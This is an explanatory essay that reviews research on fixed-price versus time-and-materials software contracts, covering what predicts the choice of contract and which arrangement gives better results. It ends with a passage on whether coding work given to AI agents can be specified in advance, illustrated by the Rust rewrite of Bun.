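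The contract figures can leave out a lot of software work, as they do for the bank Fink and Lichtenstein studied. Its IT department had about 3,000 permanent employees and 2,000 contractors. The bank's staff developed some systems with help from outside consultants and programmers, and the bank handed others to about 100 vendors. The 237 contracts cover only the work it handed over. Consultants who work under a client's own managers usually charge for their time, so a bank with three fixed-price contracts for every hourly one may still have paid for most of its software by time.

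The split between outsourced and in-house work is changing again. Executives told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that they were losing some work altogether because customers now use AI to do it in-house. If a company used to buy its reporting tools at a fixed price and now has two employees build them with an AI coding agent, the fixed-price share of outsourced work falls, even though no client and vendor have changed how they do business with each other.

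## What predicts the contract that is chosen

If the agile critics are right, we should expect clients to pay by the hour for software with uncertain requirements and keep fixed prices for software they can describe. Industry totals can't test this, because a client with mostly fixed-price contracts may just buy a lot of simple systems. A better test is to take many projects from one company's records and see which type of contract each one got.

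The rival explanations predict different patterns. If trust determines the choice of contract, clients should give time-and-materials contracts to vendors they already know, however precise the specification is. If vendors have more bargaining power than clients, each project should have whichever contract earns the vendor more.

### An Indian vendor's projects

*Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) studied 93 projects that a leading Indian vendor carried out for clients abroad. According to the paper's erratum, 55 had fixed prices and 38 were on time and materials. A library record for a 2009 reprint dates the data to 1995–1998.

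*Week 7_Gopal et al.(2003)_Xue Guo*, a summary for a university course, lists four groups of possible influences that the researchers tested: development risks, the client's knowledge, bargaining power and market conditions. The researchers measured these partly through questionnaires, which asked several questions about each concept. Time and materials was more likely when the requirements were uncertain, when the team was large, and when the vendor had trouble finding and keeping trained staff.

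Agile critics would expect the result for uncertain requirements, but the other two need a different explanation. Fink and Lichtenstein point out that larger projects were more often on time and materials even after Gopal's team controlled for uncertain requirements. This suggests that team size was not just a sign of vague requirements, even though large systems are harder to describe. A vendor may know exactly what a large system has to do and still misjudge how long forty programmers will need to build it.

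A vendor that expects resignations to leave it short of staff has a reason to insist on hourly payment, even if the specification is perfect. Suppose two of the programmers on the clinic's booking system resign in the third month, and their replacements need 100 hours to learn the code. The vendor bears the $8,000 cost of those hours under a fixed price, but can bill the clinic $10,000 for them under time and materials.

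The vendor also earned more on time-and-materials projects, even after the researchers controlled for other project characteristics. This is consistent with vendors pushing for hourly payment because it pays better, but also with clients choosing it for their own reasons and vendors happening to benefit.

All 93 projects came from one firm, so the pattern may partly reflect that firm's policy. The sample also mixed maintenance with new development, although a vendor can estimate maintenance on a familiar system more easily than new development. The contract may also have influenced the answers about uncertainty. Clients paying by the hour can change their minds more easily, so they may do it more often. If a manager filled in the questionnaire after the work was finished, a project with many changes could look as if its requirements had been uncertain from the start.

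### What the vendor would have earned under the other contract

A vendor can't tell which contract to prefer by comparing average profits, because different projects get different contracts. Suppose some of its clients answer questions promptly and others take weeks. On a job for a prompt client, the vendor would earn $25,000 at a fixed price and $20,000 by the hour. On a job for a slow one, it would earn nothing at a fixed price and $15,000 by the hour. If it signs fixed prices only with prompt clients and bills slow ones by the hour, its average profit will be $25,000 on fixed-price jobs and $15,000 on hourly ones. A manager who concluded that fixed prices are more profitable, and offered them to the slow clients too, would give up $15,000 in profit on each of those clients' jobs.

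A researcher could allow for this by recording how promptly clients answer, but a vendor's managers know many things that nobody records. In *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan (2008) tried to correct for these unrecorded differences, using the same 93 projects. They used an endogenous switching regression, which estimates the choice of contract together with a separate profit equation for each contract type.

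In the standard version, a project gets a time-and-materials contract if *γz* + *u* is greater than zero, where *z* is the recorded facts about the project, *γ* is their weights, and *u* is everything unrecorded that affected the choice. Profit under time and materials is *βx* + *e*, where *x* is the recorded facts that affect profit, *β* is their weights, and *e* is the unrecorded influences. If a manager's private opinion of the client affects both the contract and the profit, *u* and *e* are correlated, and an ordinary regression gives the wrong *β*.

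The economist James Heckman showed how to remove this bias. If *u* and *e* follow a normal distribution, the average *e* among the projects that got time and materials is proportional to

*λ* = *φ*(*γz*) / *Φ*(*γz*),

where *Φ*(*γz*) is the probability that a project with those recorded facts would get time and materials, and *φ* is the height of the normal curve at the same point. A project that had a 90 percent chance of time and materials and got it has a *λ* of about 0.2. One that had only a 20 percent chance and got it anyway has a *λ* of 1.4, because there was probably some strong hidden reason for the choice. Adding *λ* to the profit equation separates the effect of those hidden reasons from the effects of the recorded facts. A similar term corrects the equation for fixed prices. The researcher can then use the two equations to estimate what each project would have earned under the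 other contract.

Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan found that different factors affected the vendor's profit under fixed-price and time-and-materials contracts. The vendor would have preferred a fixed price for larger and longer projects with bigger teams, and time and materials when the risk of losing staff was high. They explain the preference for fixed prices by the vendor knowing things the client doesn't. Under a fixed price, a vendor that can save 10 percent of its costs by reusing code from an earlier job keeps $8,000 on a job costing $80,000 and $80,000 on one costing $800,000.

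In the same sample, larger projects were more likely to be on time and materials, although the vendor would apparently have gained from fixing their prices. This doesn't fit well with the idea that vendors choose whichever contract pays best. Perhaps clients didn't want to pay what the vendor would have charged for a firm price. The vendor may also have been willing to give up some expected profit to avoid the risk of a disastrous overrun. The result for staff turnover fits the profit explanation much better, because the contracts used tended to be the type that benefited the vendor.

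The correction works best when the researcher knows of something that affects the choice of contract but doesn't directly affect profit, such as a client's rule that all its contracts must have fixed prices. Otherwise, the result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. With only 38 time-and-materials projects, a few unusual ones could also change the estimates considerably.

### Putting a ceiling on the bill

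A client can limit the bill without fixing the price by agreeing to pay for time and materials up to a cap. Kalnins and Mayer (2004), in *Relationships and Hybrid Contracts*, studied 394 contracts for information technology services and treated these capped contracts as separate from fixed-fee and ordinary time-and-materials contracts.

Suppose the clinic agrees to pay $100 an hour up to $120,000. Under the federal rules on ceilings, the vendor could stop work when the money ran out. Here, assume instead that it has promised to finish the main features whatever they cost. Its costs are $80 an hour, as before, and the alternatives are a fixed price of $100,000 or $100 an hour without a ceiling. The vendor's profit would be:

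| Hours the job takes | Fixed price | Capped at $120,000 | Time and materials |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 700 | $44,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,200 | $4,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 1,500 | –$20,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

Up to 1,200 hours, the capped contract works like ordinary time and materials. After that, each hour costs the vendor $80 and brings in nothing, so the vendor has the same reason to finish quickly as under a fixed price. It will start to watch its hours before it reaches the ceiling, because it can foresee the loss.

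Kalnins and Mayer, as summarised by Fink and colleagues, expected ceilings when costs are moderately uncertain. If the clinic's job will almost certainly take between 950 and 1,050 hours, the vendor can offer a fixed price without charging much for risk, and that price gives it the strongest incentive to be efficient. If the job could take anywhere from 500 to 4,000 hours, no ceiling works well. The vendor would refuse a ceiling of $120,000 because it could lose $200,000. It might accept $300,000, but then it could work for 3,000 hours before it had any reason to save time. A ceiling is most useful between these extremes, because it can be high enough for the vendor to accept and still low enough to protect the clinic.

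A vendor on a fixed price may be tempted to cut quality. This does little harm if the client can easily test everything that matters, but if the client can't tell good code from bad, ordinary time and materials is safer. Time and materials with a price ceiling may be acceptable if the client can check some of the work but not all of it, because the vendor is tempted to cut quality only when the money is running out.

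In their 394 contracts, Kalnins and Mayer found that time and materials was more common when costs were hard to estimate beforehand and when quality was expensive to measure afterwards. The agile critique predicts the cost result but doesn't explain the quality result. A client may know exactly what it wants and still pay by the hour because it couldn't prove that a fixed-price vendor had delivered something worse than it had asked for.

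Two firms were also more likely to choose time and materials if they had worked together before at the particular site. This suggests that a good relationship may depend on the people who have worked together. If the clinic belonged to a national chain, a vendor's good record at the chain's headquarters might not reassure a clinic manager who had never met the vendor's programmers.

Kalnins and Mayer also expected clients to use ceilings with vendors they didn't yet know well, but Fink and colleagues say the data didn't support this expectation. The contracts covered information technology services in general, not only custom software, so some may have been much easier to specify than a new booking system.

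### Five kinds of contract at one bank

Fink and colleagues examined 270 software contracts from the European bank they studied and found that about a third were neither ordinary fixed-price nor ordinary time-and-materials contracts. They sorted the contracts into five types, according to what the bank and the vendor settled before signing and what they left for later.

| Type | Settled before signing | Settled after signing |
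|---|---|---|
| Frozen fixed price | The whole specification and the price | Nothing, because the contract allows no changes |
| Ordinary fixed price | The whole specification, the price and a procedure for changes | Any changes and what they cost |
| Mixed | A full specification and price for some parts, a rough specification and daily rates for others | Changes to the fixed-price parts, and the details of the rest |
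| Capped time and materials | A rough specification, daily rates and a ceiling | The details of how the software will work |
| Uncapped time and materials | A rough specification and daily rates | The details, and in effect the total price |

A frozen contract, which allows no changes, would suit the clinic if it wanted an exact copy of its sister clinic's booking system from a firm it had never used. The vendor couldn't bid low and then earn its profit on changes. But the clinic would have to live with every mistake in the specification or sign another contract to fix it. Managers at the bank said they seldom used frozen contracts, because these required the most complete design.

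A ban on changes limits the client's main risk under a fixed price, as a ceiling does under hourly payment. The bank could also divide a project between the two forms of payment. Fink and colleagues cite Banerjee and Duflo's observation that in mixed contracts the vendor was usually paid by the hour for the specification and design, then a fixed price for programming and testing.

The five contract types differed in size and in the vendors that got them. In the table below, each type's share of the total price is based on its number of contracts multiplied by their average price. "Earlier business" is the value of contracts the vendor had already signed with the bank since January 2000.

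| Type | Contracts | Share of contracts | Share of total price | Average price | Vendor's average earlier business |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen fixed price | 42 | 16% | 8% | $170,000 | $0.4 million |
| Ordinary fixed price | 139 | 51% | 46% | $284,000 | $4.6 million |
| Mixed | 32 | 12% | 24% | $632,000 | $5.8 million |
| Capped time and materials | 14 | 5% | 5% | $321,000 | $3.7 million |
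| Uncapped time and materials | 43 | 16% | 16% | $324,000 | $7.1 million |

The clearest difference is between the two kinds of fixed-price contract. Vendors with frozen contracts had previously done less than a tenth as much business with the bank as those with ordinary fixed-price contracts. Only a third of the frozen contracts went to local vendors, compared with 86 percent of the ordinary ones. Vendors with capped contracts had previously done about half as much business with the bank as those with uncapped ones, but only 14 contracts had a ceiling, and vendors' histories varied so much that chance could easily explain part of the gap.

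To test the pattern, Fink and colleagues scored each contract for completeness, from 5 for a frozen specification to 1 for uncapped time and materials. They expected lower scores for uncertain projects, because a complete contract would be expensive to write, and higher scores for unfamiliar vendors, because it would protect the bank better. They had no direct measure of uncertainty, so they assumed that expensive and long projects were more uncertain and that projects with many intermediate deliveries tied to payments were less uncertain. They judged familiarity by the vendor's earlier business and whether it was local.

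All five measures pointed in the expected direction. After allowing for the vendor's size and age and the length of the contract documents, the researchers found statistically significant effects for price, intermediate deliveries, earlier business and location, and a weaker one for duration. Together, these factors accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in the scores. When the researchers merged the five contract types into two or three, the familiarity measures had weaker effects and often lost significance. This may help explain why Banerjee and Duflo found no clear link between past dealings and contract type. A client that distrusts a vendor may keep the fixed price but ban changes, and researchers who record only "fixed price" will miss that difference.

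The number of intermediate deliveries is a questionable measure of project uncertainty, because the contract may determine it. A fixed-price vendor usually wants to be paid in stages, which requires defining when each stage is complete, whereas a time-and-materials vendor can bill every month. Ordinary fixed-price contracts averaged 2.6 intermediate deliveries and uncapped time-and-materials contracts averaged 0.6, but this difference could reflect billing habits as much as uncertainty.

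Price has a similar problem, since a fixed price may include a charge for risk. Fink and colleagues tried to correct for this by first predicting each price from how closely the new system connected to the bank's other systems, which one of the researchers had rated on a five-point scale. Using the predicted prices gave much the same result. But this check works only if the connections affect the choice of contract only through price. For example, the clinic's link to its old records system would make the work harder to estimate, and might lead the vendor to ask for hourly payment even if the whole job were cheap.

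### Why larger projects are more often paid by the hour

Fink and Lichtenstein's later paper covers almost the same contracts, leaving out the mixed ones, so it examines the same bank in more detail but does not independently test the earlier findings.

More expensive projects were more likely to be on time and materials. The estimates imply that a contract with ten times the price had about two and a half times the odds of hourly payment. Longer projects were not significantly more likely to be paid by the hour once price was taken into account. Longer projects don't always cost more, since a team of thirty can spend more in four months than a team of three does in two years.

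Fink and Lichtenstein proposed that large projects get hourly contracts because they are expensive to specify. Interactions between features multiply as a system grows, so the same level of detail takes more work per dollar of software. Clients therefore write specifications that are less detailed relative to the project's size. With less detail, the vendor can't price the work reliably, and the two sides agree on hourly payment.

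To test this, they first confirmed that price predicted the type of contract, and then found that higher-priced projects had less detail for their size. Finally, they put price, duration, detail and the vendor's earlier business into one equation. Less detail and more earlier business still made time and materials more likely, but price no longer had a significant effect. They concluded that detail fully accounted for the effect of price.

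Fink and Lichtenstein measured a contract's "detail" by counting its milestones, including payments, deliveries, meetings and approvals, and dividing the total by the price in thousands of dollars. By this measure, a $500,000 contract with five milestones is less detailed than a $50,000 contract with two, scoring 0.01 rather than 0.04.

Dividing by price almost inevitably makes expensive projects look less detailed, unless milestones increase as fast as cost. There is no obvious reason they should, since a client may want to review progress every six weeks whether the team has four people or forty. In the full set of 270 contracts, more expensive projects had slightly more intermediate deliveries. So the finding that large projects have less detail comes partly from dividing by price.

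Milestones are also a weak measure of what a specification contains. A 400-page specification with one final delivery would score lower than a two-page sketch with four monthly payments at the same price. As with the deliveries in the earlier paper, a fixed price may be the reason for the milestones. If so, hourly contracts would have fewer of them even when the bank knew exactly what it wanted.

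Fink and Lichtenstein repeated one part of their analysis using the plain number of milestones. The result supported a more modest claim, that price mattered less to the choice of contract when a project had many milestones. They didn't repeat the three-step test this way, so the result can't support the conclusion that detail fully explains the effect of price.

The modest claim is still useful to a client. One of the bank's 30 especially large contracts, those above about $680,000, was for improving an existing system. This made the work relatively easy to describe in detail, and the bank gave it a fixed price. The clinic could also use a fixed price if it later extended its booking page to ten more sites. The project would be large, but the clinic and the vendor would already know how the page worked.

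### Uncertainty, trust or profit?

The evidence that uncertainty predicts the choice of contract is fairly good. Gopal and colleagues asked directly about uncertain requirements and found that they made time-and-materials contracts more likely, as the agile critics would expect. Kalnins and Mayer found a similar effect when costs were hard to estimate. The bank studies are weaker evidence, because a high price or a long schedule can reflect many things besides uncertainty.

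Another study of a large European bank, probably the same one, suggests how uncertainty affects the choice. Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink (2016), in *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs*, examined how extensively 210 software contracts provided for protecting the parties, coordinating their work and making later changes. Uncertainty gives a client a reason to write a longer contract, but they found that a preference for time and materials cancelled out this effect. For example, instead of drafting ten clauses on what happens if it takes over another practice, the clinic could pay by the hour and decide what it needs if the takeover happens.

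Familiarity also matters, though it is different from trust, and the bank's frozen contracts are the best evidence for it. A vendor that has built six systems for a bank knows the bank's databases and staff, so it can start from a rough specification without misunderstanding it. Fink and Lichtenstein add that the two firms have already paid to set up procedures for checking hours. Both are reasons to use time and materials with a familiar vendor, even if the client has no opinion about its honesty.

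The bank studies also measured familiarity imperfectly, because they counted only business since January 2000. A vendor that had worked for the bank throughout the 1990s would appear new to it in February 2000. Later contracts automatically had more time to accumulate a history. If the bank's managers became more willing to pay by the hour during those three years for some other reason, the change would look like an effect of familiarity.

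Vendor profit is the weakest of the three as a general explanation. The Indian vendor earned more under time and materials, but its large projects often had hourly contracts even though fixed prices would probably have earned it more. Bargaining power may still have influenced the choice. At the bank, larger vendors tended to get less complete contracts, one of the strongest effects Fink and colleagues found. A large vendor can more easily refuse a frozen specification. But it may also have a better reputation, or more staff to replace programmers who leave, so the link with size doesn't show that bargaining power was the cause.

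These researchers observed contracts that clients and vendors had already agreed on, often for unrecorded reasons, rather than assigning contracts at random. If a bank gives its most uncertain projects to the vendors it knows best, as the Indian firms Rathinam studied suggested clients do, the effects of uncertainty and familiarity will be hard to separate. Statistical controls help only with recorded differences. The problem is especially serious for profit. To measure how a contract affects profit, a researcher would ideally take similar projects and choose at random which ones got a fixed price, but few clients would agree to that for a $300,000 system.

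The link between uncertainty and hourly payment may also have weakened over time. Dongus, Yetton and colleagues (2014), in *Transaction Cost Economics and Industry Maturity in IT Outsourcing*, combined 29 studies covering 6,343 projects. They concluded that uncertainty helped explain the choice between fixed prices and time and materials when the outsourcing industry was young, but not after it matured. They attribute the change to more standardised services and better-informed clients. In surveys they cite, the share of respondents who considered outsourced IT services highly standardised rose from 42 percent in 2007 to 71 percent in 2011–12.

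This explanation is more convincing for running a network than for writing custom software, and Dongus's sample included both kinds of work. Standard services also involve less uncertainty, which makes any link between uncertainty and the choice of contract harder to detect. Fixed prices per sprint may have weakened the link by letting clients buy uncertain software projects without an hourly contract, but Dongus and colleagues didn't test this.

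## Which arrangement gave better results?

The strongest evidence against fixed prices comes from Magne Jørgensen's group at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, which found that fixed-price contracts were often associated with software that brought the client little benefit. However, studies of an Indian vendor suggest that software was better under fixed prices.

### Norwegian projects

*Hva kjennetegner IT-prosjekter som lykkes?* ("What characterises IT projects that succeed?"; Jørgensen, 2018) summarised several years of the group's work for Norwegian public agencies. In one survey, respondents judged IT projects by five criteria. The table shows the share they considered successful under fixed payment, hourly payment, contracts labelled "agile", and contracts that split the risk between client and vendor.

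| | Fixed price | Hourly | "Agile" | Shared risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benefits to the client | 0% | 59% | 29% | 22% |
| Quality | 22% | 24% | 43% | 22% |
| Budget | 33% | 31% | 71% | 22% |
| Time | 11% | 29% | 43% | 44% |
| Efficiency | 0% | 19% | 29% | 33% |

Jørgensen doesn't give the group sizes, but the percentages fit about 9 fixed-price projects and 17 hourly ones. On benefits, none of the 9 fixed-price projects would then have succeeded, against 10 of the 17 hourly ones. If the contract made no difference, all ten successes would fall in the hourly group only about once in 270 times. However, benefits showed the widest gap of the five criteria, and the widest of several gaps in a small sample usually overstates the true difference. Fixed-price projects did no better than hourly ones at keeping to budget, although clients choose fixed prices largely to control costs.

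A published paper had similar results and may use some of the same answers. In *A Survey on the Characteristics of Projects with Success*, Jørgensen (2016) asked 63 Norwegian software professionals about their last completed project. Fixed-price projects delivered fewer benefits than the others, as did projects whose clients had chosen the vendor mainly for its low price.

The group also interviewed public agencies about 35 projects. Its breakdown by contract covers 34 of them:

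| Contract | Went well | Some problems | Serious trouble or stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hourly, or target price without a cap | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Fixed price, or target price with a cap | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the 10 projects in the second row had serious trouble, compared with 1 of the 19 in the first row. That one was an internal project with technical problems. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 28 times.

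Under a target-price contract, the client and vendor agree on an expected cost and share any overrun or saving. Suppose the clinic sets a target of $100,000 for 1,000 hours and pays half the usual rate, $50, for each hour beyond that. If the job takes 1,500 hours, the clinic pays $125,000 and the vendor, whose costs are $120,000, still makes a $5,000 profit. If the clinic's payment is capped at $110,000, the vendor loses $10,000 instead. The payment reaches the cap after 1,200 hours, and the vendor then bears the full cost of each further hour, as it would under a fixed price.

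Jørgensen therefore grouped capped target prices with fixed ones, and described the typical troubled project as one with a capped target price and an estimate that was too low. In a separate survey, 90 percent of respondents agreed that a cap made people pay more attention to the specification and less to what would help the client most. Another 68 percent agreed that it gave the client more administrative work, although a client might expect a cap to save it the trouble of checking hours. (The two percentages overlap, since the same people answered both questions.)

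### How a fixed price might cause trouble

Jørgensen's explanation begins with how clients choose a vendor. A client asking for a fixed price tends to compare total prices and give less weight to skill. The lowest bidder may have underestimated the job, as Poppendieck also argued, and a vendor that is losing money is more likely to take advantage of the client.

After signing, clients tend to leave the project to the vendor. Clients told the group that fixed and target prices often made it hard to decide who worked on the software. In about a third of the public projects, clients managed staffing person by person, and only 8 percent of those projects had problems. All six projects staffed with people picked from several vendors succeeded. Among projects with one large vendor and a fixed-price type of contract, 67 percent had problems.

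Under a fixed-price contract, the client and the developer talk more about what the specification covers than about what would help the client, and they come to see changes as a threat. They also hear from users later and less often.

In the Norwegian survey, projects that changed a lot did better than stable ones. Respondents considered 67 percent of projects successful in delivering benefits when outside events or the team's own learning had greatly changed the needs, requirements or solution, compared with 21 percent when little had changed. Projects with many changes also did better on budget, at 47 percent compared with 27 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the view that changes mainly reflect poor preparation. But it doesn't prove that changing the requirements helps, because an attentive client will notice more things to change and may also run the project better in other ways.

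Managing the expected benefits during the work seems to have mattered more than writing a business case at the start. Of the 15 public projects that kept checking and managing those benefits, 3 had problems, compared with 7 of the other 20. Projects that began with a formal business case had problems slightly more often than those that didn't.

A client can avoid much of this harm and still keep the fixed price. The clinic could choose its vendor for skill, insist on meeting the programmers, and have the receptionist try the booking page every two weeks. If Jørgensen is right, clients are less likely to take these steps under a fixed-price contract, but the contract doesn't forbid them.

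### Small jobs on online marketplaces

The group's most dramatic figure comes from more than 400,000 small projects with clients and vendors in many countries. After the group adjusted for project size, client and vendor skill, and other differences, fixed-price projects were 14 times as likely to fail as others. A project counted as a failure if it was cancelled or the client rated the work "poor" or worse, and 14 percent of all the projects failed.

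The data probably come from the marketplace vWorker. Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* covers 785,325 vWorker projects from 2001 to 2012. Their average price was $146, and nearly all were fixed-price. If about 14 percent of the fixed-price projects failed, a 14-fold difference in failure rates would mean that only about 1 percent of the hourly ones did.

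Such a low rate may partly reflect how the website recorded failures. Cancellations made up about 80 percent of the failures in the vWorker study. A client with an hourly contract who dislikes a programmer's first two hours of work can pay for them and stop, perhaps without recording a cancellation. Under a fixed-price contract, stopping halfway leaves an unfinished job that somebody has to cancel. The same disappointment could therefore count as a failure under a fixed-price contract but as a short, completed job under an hourly one.

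The vWorker study also helps to test Jørgensen's explanation, because it measured how a low bid affected the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success). Choosing a bid at least 20 percent below the average raised those odds by about a fifth, compared with choosing one at or above the average. This supports the warning about cheap bids, but the effect is far too small to account for the 14-fold gap. Earlier work together had a much larger effect, cutting the odds of failure to about a sixth of what they otherwise were. A tenfold increase in price doubled the odds of failure.

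The client's record mattered almost as much as the vendor's. Few past failures on either side were associated with about half the odds of another failure. Since nearly all these jobs had fixed prices, the result suggests that a fixed price can work well for a reliable client. If the clinic has one manager who answers questions within a day and keeps to her decisions, a vendor can trust the specification and quote a firm price without adding much for risk. Elaborate contract clauses are a poor substitute for a reliable client, since a deadline for the clinic's answers won't help if its six doctors keep overruling one another.

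On Upwork, the largest freelancing website, hourly contracts did worse than fixed-price ones. Seifried, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 143,000 transactions in *What drives project success in online labour markets?* and found that both clients and freelancers considered hourly projects less successful. They attribute this to the monitoring that comes with hourly pay, which can make people feel that the other side has broken an unwritten understanding. Huang and Wang (2023) found in *Contract Choice, Moral Hazard, and Performance Evaluation* that clients also gave lower ratings to hourly data-analysis projects. They suspect that freelancers put in less effort when paid by the hour. The gap was smaller for work that needed more expertise.

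These results make it hard to argue from online marketplaces that hourly payment is generally better, though they don't directly contradict the vWorker figure. A client who has watched a freelancer's hours add up may be more willing to complain but less likely to cancel the job.

### Better quality under fixed prices in India

*The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), a study of 100 projects at a leading Indian vendor, found higher quality under fixed prices than under time and materials. This was because the vendor put its better-trained people on the fixed-price projects, where it stood to lose more.

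Higher-quality projects were more profitable for vendors only under fixed prices. Suppose a careless programmer causes a fault in the clinic's booking system that takes 50 hours to fix. If the price is fixed, the vendor loses $4,000 in wages and overheads. If the clinic pays $100 for each of those hours, the vendor makes a $1,000 profit. A vendor working for a fixed price may be tempted to skimp on work the client can't inspect, but it also has to pay for fixing any fault that surfaces before delivery or under a warranty.

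The staffing explanation limits what a client can conclude from this. A vendor with ten excellent programmers can put all ten on its fixed-price projects and leave weaker teams for the clients who pay by the hour. If every client insisted on a fixed price, the vendor would still have only ten excellent programmers. So one client could gain by switching, but the vendor's clients as a group might not.

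Gopal and Koka, in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, studied 105 projects, 61 at a fixed price and 44 on time and materials, by a Bangalore vendor with about 5,000 employees. They asked the vendor's managers how flexible the two sides had been about payment, warranties, testing, disputes and project management. Flexibility raised the vendor's profit only in the fixed-price projects and quality only in the time-and-materials projects.

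Their explanation is that goodwill helps the side with more to lose under the contract. Under a fixed price, a flexible clinic might excuse the vendor from a minor promise in the specification. Under time and materials, a flexible vendor might assign a better programmer than the contract requires. On this evidence, a clinic with a fixed-price contract has little reason to expect better software in return for its patience.

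The vendor's own managers judged the quality, which weakens the finding. For 46 of the projects, Gopal and Koka could compare the ratings with counts of modification requests and of defects in acceptance testing. Managers gave lower ratings to projects with more of either, as expected. But they also rated fixed-price projects higher than hourly ones with the same duration, effort, defects and modification requests. They may have noticed strengths that the counts didn't measure, or they may have thought better of projects with a clear end.

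### What agile methods added

The Norwegian studies also suggest which parts of agile development matter. In the survey of contracts and success, projects that respondents called agile succeeded more often than others, by 16 percentage points on benefits and 2 on budget. The advantage was 29 points on both measures for projects with a flexible scope, and 22 points on both for projects that frequently delivered software into actual use.

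Agile teams that neither put software into use frequently nor had the client evaluate it thoroughly did worse than non-agile teams. The 2016 paper similarly found below-average benefits from agile projects that lacked either a flexible scope or frequent delivery to the client.

Among the public projects, 94 percent delivered software in stages, but only 20 percent frequently put it into use, and all of that 20 percent went well. When teams delivered often but put the software into use only a few times, 71 percent of projects went well. Half of the projects that delivered often without putting any software into use had problems. Among agile projects, 87 percent of those with a flexible scope went well, compared with 58 percent of those with a fixed scope.

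Critics often argue that agile methods suit only small projects because large ones need more planning. Jørgensen tested this in *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?*, using 101 projects described by people at a 2015 seminar in Oslo. The table shows the share of projects with at least acceptable results on all three of benefits, cost and time, with the number of projects in brackets.

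| Budget | Agile | Partly agile | Not agile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under €1 million | 72% (18) | 60% (20) | 60% (10) |
| €1–10 million | 46% (15) | 40% (5) | 0% (6) |
| Over €10 million | 67% (9) | 60% (15) | 0% (3) |

The method made little difference to the results of small projects, but none of the nine larger projects that didn't use agile methods had acceptable results. Nine projects are too few to conclude that waterfall doesn't work, but the table doesn't support the idea that agile methods fail as projects grow.

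The labels are also less reliable than they look, because respondents decided how agile a project had been after they knew how it had turned out. Jørgensen warns that believers in agile may decide that a failed project wasn't truly agile. Questions about whether real users received the software, or whether the scope could change, are less open to this bias, so the results on those practices are more convincing than a comparison of labels.

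### Useful software and software with few defects

The Norwegian and Indian results seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Jørgensen's strongest results concern benefits to the client, while the Indian studies measured profit and the vendor's view of quality. In the Norwegian survey, fixed-price and hourly projects had nearly the same success rate on quality, at 22 and 24 percent.

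Suppose one vendor builds the clinic a booking page that matches the specification and never crashes, but patients find it confusing and keep calling. Another vendor's page occasionally sends a reminder twice but halves the number of calls. The first vendor's manager could truthfully report higher quality, but the second page would be more useful to the clinic. A fixed price might encourage the first result by rewarding careful work on the wrong features.

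In the 2016 survey, finishing on time, on budget and with the specified functions had little connection with how much the client benefited. A client that judges its contracts by how many projects stayed within budget could therefore favour the type of contract that produces less useful software.

In the survey of large and small projects, people working for clients also considered more projects acceptable (66 percent) than people working for vendors did (46 percent). Their ratings of benefits alone were much closer. Nobody in these surveys measured benefits directly, for example by counting how many calls the receptionist no longer had to take.

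### Did the contracts cause the results?

A client with no programmers has good reason to want a fixed price, because it can't supervise hourly work. The same client may write a poor specification, choose a weak vendor and take weeks to answer questions, so its project could fail under any contract. Fixed-price projects would then fail more often even if the pricing didn't cause the failures. Clients also tend to use fixed-price contracts with unfamiliar vendors, and on vWorker, jobs between strangers failed far more often.

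Other differences favour fixed prices. Clients more often pay by the hour when the requirements are uncertain, so the fixed-price projects should be easier. If they still did worse, the contract is more likely to be a cause. Jørgensen concludes that fixed prices themselves cause problems, partly because the marketplace result held after adjustment for the skill of both sides. The adjustment couldn't account for what the website didn't record, such as how clearly the client knew what it wanted.

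An experiment can prevent clients from sorting themselves in this way. Jørgensen and Grov (2021), in *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types*, invited 57 experienced freelancers to do a two-hour trial task. They randomly assigned the 36 who did it acceptably to submit either an hourly or a fixed-price proposal, then accepted eight of each. Hourly payment seems to have cost less, but it did not improve how the freelancers worked or the software they produced.

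The lower cost counts against the common fear that hourly payment leads to waste. The fixed-price freelancers may have charged extra for risk. The lack of a difference in the software counts against the strongest claims for hourly payment, but with 16 projects, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The researchers had also tested the freelancers' skill beforehand, which removed much of the danger of choosing an incompetent vendor for its low price. Jørgensen describes that danger as one of the main ways a fixed price does harm.

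A government that buys hundreds of systems could settle the question with a larger experiment. It could select projects for which its officials would accept either contract, then randomly assign each one a contract type before inviting bids, so that the results would include any effect of the contract type on the choice of vendor. If the better contract raised the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 95 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

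Researchers would also have to vary scope and payment separately, because in Norway hourly contracts, flexible scope and frequent delivery tended to go together. Some projects would have a fixed price for each sprint and a changeable list of features, while others would pay by the hour for a fixed specification. A year after delivery, assessors who didn't know which type of contract each project had would count defects, add up the client's spending, including the cost of its own staff's time, and measure how many people used the software and what it saved them.

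## Can the coding work given to AI agents be specified in advance?

Coding work given to AI agents can be specified in advance when somebody has already decided what the software should do. If an existing program or a good set of tests defines the result, agents can now finish a job in days that would have taken a team a year. If nobody has decided, an agent faces the same gaps in the specification as the clinic's vendor, and it tends to fill them by guessing.

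### Copying a program that already works

The best evidence that agents' work can be specified in advance comes from rewrites, in which the new program has to do what the old one did. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to, or released the same memory twice, so Bun leaked memory and crashed. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

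Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. About 64 Claude agents worked at once at the peak, and the usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

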